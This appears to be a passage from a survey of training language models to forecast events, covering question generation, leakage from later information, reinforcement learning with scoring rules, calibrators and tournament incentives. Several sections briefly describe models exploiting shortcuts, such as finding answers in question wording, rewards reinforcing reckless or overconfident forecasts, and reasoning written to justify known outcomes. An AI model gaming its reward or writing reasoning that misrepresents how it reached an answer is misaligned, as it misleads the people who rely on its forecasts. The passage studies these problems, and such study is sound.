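People have already written many questions for forecasting sites. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes two earlier training sets, one of more than 110,000 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket and one of about 10,000 historical questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) object that the sites favour a few topics, such as American politics and cryptocurrency prices, and that most of their questions have yes-or-no answers. A model can get those right half the time with bad reasoning, and training then reinforces that reasoning.

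The answers to the questions in the OpenForesight set are names and places. A language model writes each question from an article that reports the outcome, whereas Lightning Rod's software starts from articles published before the outcome. For example, the model used a Guardian live blog of 17 July 2025 to write a question about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by that date. It added some background, rules for settling the question, and the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko.

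Chandak and colleagues built their training set from 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by five outlets, including CNN and the Hindustan Times. They used one model to write three candidate questions per article and another to check them, and kept 7% of the questions.

| Filter | Questions left |
|---|---|
| None (three candidates per article) | 744,963 |
| The article supports the answer, and the question is clear and looks forward | 295,274 |
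| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Wording does not contain the answer | 150,500 |
| Answer is not a number | 62,279 |
| Resolves after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The questions in the fourth row needed extensive repair. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text, even though the instructions forbade it. The checking model rewrote most of these, and a search for the exact answer removed the rest. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unrepaired questions, it became worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 repaired questions improved its forecasting, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

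The model receives evidence from a fixed archive of news, in extracts published at least a month before the question resolves. This gap partly guards against late reporting. If a newspaper covers a scientific result weeks after its announcement, a question written from that article will seem to resolve later than it did, and earlier articles may already contain the answer.

### Questions that exist because something happened

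Even after repair, the question about Ukraine reveals that the country will have a new prime minister, and by what date. Someone reading the news a month earlier would have had to consider whether the prime minister would be replaced at all. A model can learn from the question to pick the most likely successor, but not to judge how likely a change of government is.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found more extreme cases in Daily Oracle, a set of questions generated from daily news. One asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. They estimate that over 90% of the set is too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective. Even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right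 by exploiting shortcuts. The opposite bias occurs when an event reduces later news coverage. If a company closes in early 2025, for example, few generated questions will ask about its revenue that autumn, which would be zero.

Questions written by people can also reveal their answers to a forecaster who knows that the trainer already has them. Suppose a trainer in 2025 uses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the only answer anyone could know by 2025 is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known 2024 set by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in another set, PROPHET. They recommend using only questions for which the trainer could by now have confirmed *every* possible answer.

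Writing questions from articles that precede the cutoff, as Lightning Rod does, removes the worst of this problem, because the question writer has no access to the outcome. Discarding questions that later news doesn't settle still introduces bias.

### Search results from after the cutoff

To learn how to look for evidence, a model has to search the web as it stood at the cutoff. Search engines offer date filters, but these often let later information through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They searched Google for pages from before each question opened, fetched about 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade how much each page revealed about the answer. For 41% of questions, at least one page gave the answer directly, and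 for 71% at least one contained a major clue. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 55% and 81%. These percentages are approximate, because the grader matched human judgement exactly on only 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

Their examples show why filters fail. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a database first published in 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page listed its last update as 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by omission. For example, if a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, it reveals that there was none by 2024.

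El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 questions for which Google had returned an answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 with clean pages, the same as with no pages, and 0.11 with pages containing strong clues. Leaked answers make a forecaster look better than it is in an evaluation, and they would do more harm in training because the reward would reinforce whatever searches turned them up.

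Checking each page for later information doesn't catch every leak. Paleka and colleagues point out that a search engine ranks old pages using later data. When they searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became widely known only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Statistics can also include later information, because agencies revise them. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) traces an AI system's apparent improvement in forecasting COVID-19 hospitalisations to its use of corrected figures that forecasters did not have at the time.

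Later projects have tried several ways to prevent leaks. *LEAF* (2026), for example, uses an AI fact-checker to remove articles published after the cutoff. In one case, a single leaked article had raised a forecast from 0% to 92%. Even with the checker, experts found later information in 8 of 500 samples.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) record search results while questions are still open, so nothing in them can come from the future. They followed 150 prediction-market questions for two weeks from 14 September 2026, running searches on four commercial services every two days and storing 131,000 results. When they repeated the searches with date filters after the questions had settled, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

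Recording solves the leakage problem, but the resulting set is far smaller than OpenForesight. The searches are also fixed in advance, so a model trained on the set would learn to read evidence but not to look for it. *FutureWorld* lets agents search by training them on live questions, but training must then wait for the outcomes.

### Wrong answers and uncertain memories

Resolvers make mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automatic system, and Polymarket has sometimes settled questions wrongly. Random errors teach a model to avoid extreme probabilities. If the true chance of an event is p and the resolver records the wrong outcome with probability e, the recorded frequency of yes is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. For an event with a 1% chance and a 3% error rate, this frequency is 3.9%. A proper score rewards the model for reporting 3.9%, almost four times the true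 probability. The distortion is negligible for events near 50% and largest for rare ones, which include most disasters.

The model may also have learned the outcome during its original training. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call this parametric leakage because the information is stored in the model's parameters. Controlling the evidence given to the model cannot remove it. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for many models, but only as a rough guide for users. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it had no knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and place of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. This may have been a guess, since the press had discussed such a meeting in October.

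A model's release date is the only safe limit on how recent its training data could be. Qwen3, which both training projects used, has no official cutoff, and its most common answers when asked for one are October 2023 and June 2024. Chandak and colleagues therefore tested their model only on events from May 2025 onwards, after Qwen3's release in April. The test questions in Turtel and colleagues' *Future-as-Label* begin in February 2025, so the earliest of them predate the release.

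### Only one history

Even if a trainer eliminates all these leaks, the questions will still be connected because they come from the same world. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagines training a model to make forecasts from the standpoint of 2002. If one question is about whether there will be a recession in 2008, grading the answer changes the model's parameters. The model will then give different answers about unemployment and people's health in 2008 because it has learned about a large event that affects both, even though its reasoning hasn't improved.

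He contrasts this with predicting what will happen next year to each of a million workers, given everything known about their lives. Whether one worker is promoted or falls ill is mostly unrelated to what happens to the others, so each case is a nearly separate test of the model's reasoning.

If n outcomes all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is as uncertain as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent outcomes. A million outcomes are therefore equivalent to about 100 independent ones if the correlation is 0.01, and to about 500,000 if it is one in a million. Real questions are not equally correlated, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why the size of a question set can be a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it about large events.

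When the outcomes of many questions are correlated, a reckless forecaster can also look skilled. Suppose a toss-up election will decide the answers to 100 questions. An honest forecaster answers 50% to all of them and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A reckless one picks a winner, answers every question with 100% or 0%, and scores either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score of 1. The honest forecaster would do better over many elections, but the trainer has only one, and the reckless forecaster has a 50% chance of scoring better on it. Paleka and colleagues warn that benchmarks can rank the wrong forecaster first for this reason, and a training reward could reinforce reckless forecasting in the same way.

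Training on the questions in date order stops a model from learning who won an election before it forecasts the primaries. But by the time the model reaches a question from December, it has learned the outcomes of November's questions, so it practises only short-range forecasting. Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between training in date order and in random order, which suggests that leakage between questions did little harm on their dataset. Shulman would train a model's reasoning on data where leakage is manageable and keep large events to test whether it can forecast them.

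### Models that have read only old text

Trainers could ask a model that had read nothing written after 1930 to forecast the recessions, wars and elections of many later decades. This would give them more large events, though all from a single history. In his Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Finnveden hopes that someone will train a capable model without any data from the last 3 years, or perhaps the last 30 or 300. He mainly wants to use such models to test which kinds of reasoning work for long-range forecasts.

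He suggests training a model on all its text in chronological order and saving copies along the way, each trained only on text up to a different date. Developers would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, and nobody knows whether it would make the model less capable. For the oldest cutoffs, so little text survives that developers would have to add artificial text, and the models that write it contain information about the present.

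Several groups have built small models of this kind. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists others. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters, were trained on 80 billion tokens, and have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The largest model that its developers have described in detail is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

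Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens and tested it and four other models for contamination. They asked each model about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines and counted the answers that showed real knowledge of the event, even if the year was wrong.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events it knew | Later events it knew |
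|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low figures in the last column are weaker evidence against contamination than they seem. Most of these models can recall little of what they were trained on, so they would also fail to recall much of any leaked material. Contamination may become more visible as the models improve.

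Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records. The catalogue sometimes dated journals by the year the series began, so later volumes passed the date filter. Modern material also gets in through introductions and footnotes added to old books, and through conversation training, which usually relies on examples from modern models. When Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers, an early version of talkie began to write in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues restricted their model's practice answers to words from an old source text and a short list of common function words.

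These models are also weak, partly because of poor scans. On a test of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions.

For forecasting, which events leak matters more than how many. Levine and colleagues report that talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Information about the war would help a model answer almost every large question about the 1940s.

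## Reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes

A trainer with a scoring rule and a set of resolved questions can reward forecasts. Most projects described below use a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek researchers introduced to train models on mathematics.

### One training step

The model writes several rollouts for the same question, each with its own reasoning and final probability. The rollouts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The trainer gives each rollout a reward, such as its negative Brier score, and subtracts the group's average reward to get the rollout's *advantage*. It then changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Every word in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the algorithm treats a good argument and an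 irrelevant remark in the same rollout alike.

Suppose four rollouts give forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% for an event whose true chance, given the evidence, is 25%.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Expected advantage | Expected advantage after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.45** |
| 30% | −0.08 | 0.12 | **0.07** | 0.42 |
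| 50% | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 70% | 0.32 | −0.28 | −0.13 | −0.85 |

The 30% forecast is the closest to the truth and has the highest expected advantage before scaling, but it never scores best in a single training step. The 70% forecast scores best if the event happens, and the 10% forecast does if it doesn't. The 30% forecast comes out ahead only on average, over many questions with similar evidence. It scores 0.08 worse than the 10% forecast three times out of four and 0.32 better the fourth time, an average lead of 0.02. The trainer would need about 300 independent questions of this kind before that lead was twice its standard error, a common threshold for distinguishing an effect from chance.

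### Why the usual scaling causes overconfidence

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates to a similar size across questions, but it changes which forecast does best. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.27 if the event happens and 0.18 if it doesn't, so the division gives relatively less weight to the less likely outcome. As the last column of the table shows, the overconfident 10% forecast now ranks first.

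*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own hidden frequency of yes answers. A very simple model had to learn a probability between 1% and 99% for each category, with the log score as its reward. Standard GRPO pushed the forecast to 1% for every category whose frequency was below one half and to 99% for every category whose frequency was above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for GRPO without the division.

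They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether altering a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the theory to questions with more than two possible outcomes. They proved that the honest forecast remains the best one after subtracting the average, but that scaling trains the model towards a different target. In a large group, the target for each outcome is its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the targets add up to 100%. In the example, the true probability of 25% becomes a target of 18%.

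The distortion can also compound. If the forecasts cluster tightly around the true 25%, the formula gives a target of about 10%. Once they cluster around 10%, the next target is about 4%, and the one after that is about 1%. This is consistent with the extreme forecasts in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation. With more than two outcomes, scaling can flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

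Ye and colleagues trained matching models with and without the division. The models without it had better Brier and log scores and about the same accuracy. OpenForecaster and Mantic's forecaster, both described below, were also trained without the division, as were the models in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules.

### Gains over untrained models

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. Each question came with news headlines from before the forecast date. They presented the questions in date order and used each one only once, because repeating questions made the model memorize the outcomes.

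With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model began to mix Chinese with English and leave sentences unfinished. The researchers therefore added penalties for gibberish, unexpected foreign text and missing explanations. They also added 100,000 automatically generated questions. Both problems became less common, though some broken sentences remained.

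The resulting models were tested on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. One model was trained using GRPO without the division. Another was trained using ReMax, a related algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group's average. This second model combined seven forecasts for each question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
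| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. Only the ReMax model's lead over o1 was statistically significant, and combining seven forecasts may have contributed to it. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues reported a larger gain for Qwen3-32B, whose Brier score improved by 27% and whose calibration error halved. The trained model also outperformed a Qwen3 model seven times its size.

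Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B, to answer the open-ended questions in OpenForesight and state its confidence in each answer. They began with the same reward as Damani and colleagues' RLCR but found that it discouraged exploration on hard questions. This is likely because the reward for an answer with a low chance of being right is so small. An answer with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, receives an average reward of 0.0025, barely more than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Chandak and colleagues added a second reward for correctness. If a correct answer receives one extra point, the average rises to 0.0525. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse.

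The trained model was competitive with much larger proprietary models in accuracy and calibration on questions from May to August 2025. Its long-range predictions also became more consistent with one another. Its calibration improved on several popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, even though all the new training questions were about news events. This is encouraging for Shulman's proposal, which depends on good judgement carrying over to new subjects, but the questions in those benchmarks have known answers.

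### Research before and during training

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes an experiment that measured how much a model's forecasts depend on the evidence it has. Mantic's research agents gathered information about each question in advance and stored a summary for the forecasting model. The model then used a tool to describe several scenarios for when the event might next happen and to give each a weight. The tool combined the weighted scenarios into a probability that the event would happen before the deadline.

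Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and tested it on a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. The tournament uses a rescaled log score that gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose model in the comparison, Gemini 3 Pro. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to 69%. Without the research and the scenario tool, training added only about 3 points, and the final score was still below 38.6, the full system's score before training. The research and the tool therefore raised the score more than training did, and they also made training more effective.

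The training questions overlapped in time with the tournament, which weakens the evidence for the gain. The tournament ran in the second quarter of 2025, and the training questions came from August 2024 to December 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but it could have learned about events during the tournament from the training questions. Mantic describes no safeguard against this.

Since Mantic prepared the research in advance, its model could not learn to search from the reward. Ye and colleagues made searching part of each rollout. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model searched an archive of dated news, read articles, ran calculations and made a forecast. For most events, it did this at several dates before the event resolved, which turned the events into 3,965 training tasks.

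This version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. On 230 later events, training reduced the score from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. A model trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, and the extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the question settled.

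Ye and colleagues swapped evidence between the trained and untrained models to find where the gain came from. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the untrained model all scored between 0.011 and 0.016 better with the trained model's articles than with the untrained model's. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. The smaller improvement in searching also matters because Byrnes traces motivated reasoning largely to the choice of what to read.

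In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search, with less convincing results. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions on which traders were undecided (prices between 10% and 90%). On 265 test questions, calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 79% to almost 100%. Its Brier score was 0.254, better than those of Claude Opus 4.5 (0.256) and three other leading models.

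However, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so every model in that comparison did slightly worse than a forecaster with no information. A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is also too small to rank the first two models.

The trained model attempted 2.25 searches per question, down from 3.8, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as better discipline. The model may instead have learned that searching seldom helped, because their filter against leaked outcomes rejected many pages. In one example, the model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter blocked the pages the model tried to open, so the model used material from the 2024 election campaign instead.

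### Five scoring rules compared

These experiments differ in their models, questions and evidence, so they can't show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, published in August 2026 by Turtel and colleagues, compares scoring rules directly. The team included Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on skilled human forecasters. They trained five copies of gpt-oss-120b, each with a different reward, on 7,076 questions and tested them on 965 others. Each copy trained for 200 steps, with eight rollouts per question.

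All five rewards are strictly proper, but they respond differently to the same mistake. The *spherical* score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of p² + (1 − p)², where p is the forecast. The two *beta* scores give most weight to errors in a chosen part of the probability range, which is low probabilities for Beta(2,8) and probabilities near 50% for Beta(8,8).

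Discrimination below is the share of event pairs that a model ranks correctly, as in the rain example, counting ties as half.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
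| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Constant forecast of 28.5% | 0.204 | 0 | 0.500 | – |

The untrained model beat a constant forecast of the test set's base rate by 0.018. After training with the Brier reward, the margin roughly doubled to 0.039.

The researchers then estimated how much of each improvement came from bias, information and noise. A *biased* forecaster gives probabilities that are too high or too low overall. *Information* is the part of the variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and *noise* is the part that does not. The researchers expressed each contribution as a percentage of the Brier score that their statistical model estimated for the untrained model.

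| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

Lower bias contributed most to the improvement for every reward, although information contributed nearly as much for Beta(8,8). All five trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model, which suits a set where most questions resolve no. Reducing bias is a real improvement, but a model can do it without understanding any particular question better.

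The models trained with the log and Brier rewards had almost the same Brier score. The log-trained model was more consistent from one attempt to the next, so users who act on single forecasts may prefer it. The Brier-trained model's forecasts contained more information, which makes it better suited to ranking questions by probability, and its noise matters less to users who can combine several attempts. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's score to 0.161 and the log-trained model's to 0.163.

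Each result in the main comparison comes from one training run. When the team repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds, the average Brier scores were 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward. The Brier-trained runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the difference between the two averages means little. The log-trained models still had lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, and each reward produced the same error profile as before. The other three rewards had only one run each, and their models wrote responses of very different lengths, so their ranking is less certain.

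The log score has no lower limit, but this did little harm here, partly because the researchers treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Mantic found that training was steadier with the Brier reward than with the log reward. It attributes this to the Brier score being bounded, so a single surprising outcome can't cause an enormous update. Either rule can work for forecasting, where the model can't choose the event, and the evidence so far gives no strong reason to prefer one.

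### Noisy outcomes and damaged reasoning

A proper scoring rule gives the right incentive on average, but each update uses one outcome. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found a case in which relying on single outcomes ruined the training. At many points during an American football game, they asked a 7-billion-parameter model for the chance that the team with the ball would win, and they rewarded it according to the final result.

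The final result was a poor guide to the probability, as any single outcome is in the worked example, and the same updates made the model's chain of thought incoherent. In their survey, Xu and colleagues describe a related risk, that training on outcomes encourages a model to write reasoning that justifies the known result when the evidence available at the time did not support it.

Singh and colleagues first replaced the noisy target with the frequency at which teams in similar situations had won past games, and rewarded the model for matching it. In the earlier example, comparing forecasts with the true 25% would put the 30% forecast 0.02 ahead of the 10% forecast every time, so the trainer would no longer need hundreds of questions to detect the difference.

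They also stopped the updates from acting on the reasoning, in two ways. The first was to have the model give a probability without reasoning. The second was a *gradient mask*, which lets the model reason but makes the update increase or decrease only the probability of the final number. With the mask, the written reasoning stayed coherent and the forecast followed from it. Ma and colleagues' DCPO uses a similar separation but also trains the reasoning. Whether a forecast really depends on the written reasoning is a separate question, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) investigates with probes.

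With both changes, the model that answered directly was as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading model without special training. But its Brier score only equalled those of the leading model and of a simple statistical estimate from a table of past games, so a language model was not needed to reach that score in this setting.

The first remedy also depends on having many similar cases. Football has thousands of past plays to compare, but someone who needs the probability of a particular ceasefire to train a model has few precedents and must decide which of them count as similar. Xu and colleagues point out that grouping cases by similarity brings back some noise, because each group is finite.

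Training on single outcomes does not always fail in this way. In the comparison of scoring rules, gpt-oss-120b's calibration error fell by more than half when its reasoning was trained on single outcomes with the log reward. That model was much larger, and its questions covered many unrelated events, whereas all the plays in a football game share one result. Either difference could explain why it did better, but no experiment has separated them.

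### Correcting forecasts afterwards

If much of the gain from training comes from lower bias, a simpler method might achieve it. A *calibrator* takes a model's forecasts and adjusts them using past results. In the ten days of rain forecasts, Cara said 100% or 0% and was right four times out of five. A calibrator would learn to change her 100% to 80% and her 0% to 20%, making her forecasts the same as Ana's. It could not improve the forecasts of Ben, who always said 50%.

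*Isotonic regression* is a standard calibrator of this kind. It fits a step-shaped curve that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies and never falls as the stated probability rises. It therefore can't reverse the order of two forecasts, so discrimination hardly changes.

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) compared such methods with models trained on outcomes. They also built the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator (BBC), a language model with 1 billion parameters that reads a question and another model's forecast, then produces a corrected forecast. They trained it on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, using both the outcomes and the human forecasts. The first two columns of results below come from 1,614 later questions on those sites. The last two come from 3,208 questions on Kalshi, a prediction market absent from the calibrators' training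 data.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Brier score on Kalshi | Calibration error on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| with isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| with BBC | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| with isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
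| with BBC | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |
| *Future-as-Label* model | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |

On Metaculus and Polymarket questions, isotonic regression beat reinforcement learning for the smaller model and matched its Brier score for the larger one, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The calibrators had an advantage because Dai and colleagues fitted them to questions from the same two sites, whereas both forecasters trained with reinforcement learning had learned mainly or entirely from questions generated from news.

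Isotonic regression did much worse on Kalshi, where it increased the calibration error of both models because the correction it had learned from one set of questions did not fit another. Reinforcement learning gave mixed results on the same test. OpenForecaster was better calibrated than the model it started from, but the *Future-as-Label* model was worse than its starting model on both measures.

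BBC did better than the other methods on Kalshi, but it does more than calibrate forecasts. It also reads the question, so it can learn how often different kinds of event happen. A version that received only the question, without a forecast, had a Brier score of 0.140 on Metaculus and Polymarket, about the same as Qwen3-8B with isotonic regression. A model can apparently score well on these questions with little reasoning about the particular case.

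Reinforcement learning still improved discrimination, from 0.633 to 0.663 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.661 to 0.677 for the larger one, while isotonic regression left it almost unchanged. The two approaches can also be combined. With BBC, OpenForecaster had a Brier score of 0.136 and discrimination of 0.690, compared with 0.137 and 0.673 for the original Qwen3-8B with BBC. For someone who needs only a probability, the outcome training added little beyond better discrimination.

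A more basic limitation of a calibrator for Shulman's proposal is that it corrects the number a model reports but not the belief that guides the model's actions.

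## Tournaments and prediction markets as the source of reward

Shulman named tournaments and prediction markets as sources of reward in the original comment. A market can influence how a model acts, unlike a calibrator, because a trader's earnings depend on what it does with a probability. Proper scores, tournament rankings and market profits encourage different behaviour, although accurate forecasters tend to do well by any of these measures. A proper score rewards accuracy on each question, regardless of other people's forecasts. A tournament prize rewards scoring higher than everyone else, and a market rewards disagreeing with the price and turning out to be right.

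### Why prizes for rank reward exaggeration

A proper score stops rewarding honesty when only the top scorer gets a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first forecaster gets the better Brier score only if the event doesn't happen, so she estimates her chance of winning at 20%. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimated chance to 80%, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18.

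The best forecaster may even have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a 50% chance, for which Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice never wins. The same problem would arise in training if only the best-scoring rollout in each group earned a reward. In the earlier example of four rollouts, the 30% forecast would never earn anything, although it was the closest to the truth.

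People do respond to this incentive. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, to predict American college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which carried prizes.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that when one forecaster is far ahead, honesty may not be the best way to win even if the tournament has many questions, contrary to what some experts had assumed. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 90% to every event and her rival always says 50%, which gives him a Brier score of 0.25. She beats him if more than 70% of the events happen when she reports honestly, but she needs only more than 60% to happen if she reports 70%. Over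 ten events, this raises her chance of winning from about 96% to 99%, counting a tie as half a win. A forecaster who is ahead protects her lead by moving her forecasts towards her rivals', while one who is behind exaggerates to make her score more variable. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will stay roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts.

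### Lotteries that make honesty pay

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner, no competition can always make honesty strictly the best choice. They therefore use a lottery in which each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser scores forecasts between 0 and 1, for example with one minus the Brier score, and raises or lowers each forecaster's chance by 1/n of the difference between their score and the average of the others' scores. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. The log score can't be used here because it has no lower limit, so a forecaster's chance could become negative.

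Those two percentages also show the drawback, which is that accuracy barely improves a forecaster's chance of winning. For tournaments with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster wins if there are enough events, but the number required can be very large. According to Frongillo and colleagues' formulas, the lotteries need about 444,000 events to guarantee with 95% confidence that the winner is within 0.1 of the best of 100 forecasters in squared error. Picking the highest scorer would need about 1,500 if everyone were honest. Fewer events may be enough in practice. Frongillo and colleagues also propose a compromise that needs far fewer events than the lotteries but makes forecasters only approximately honest.

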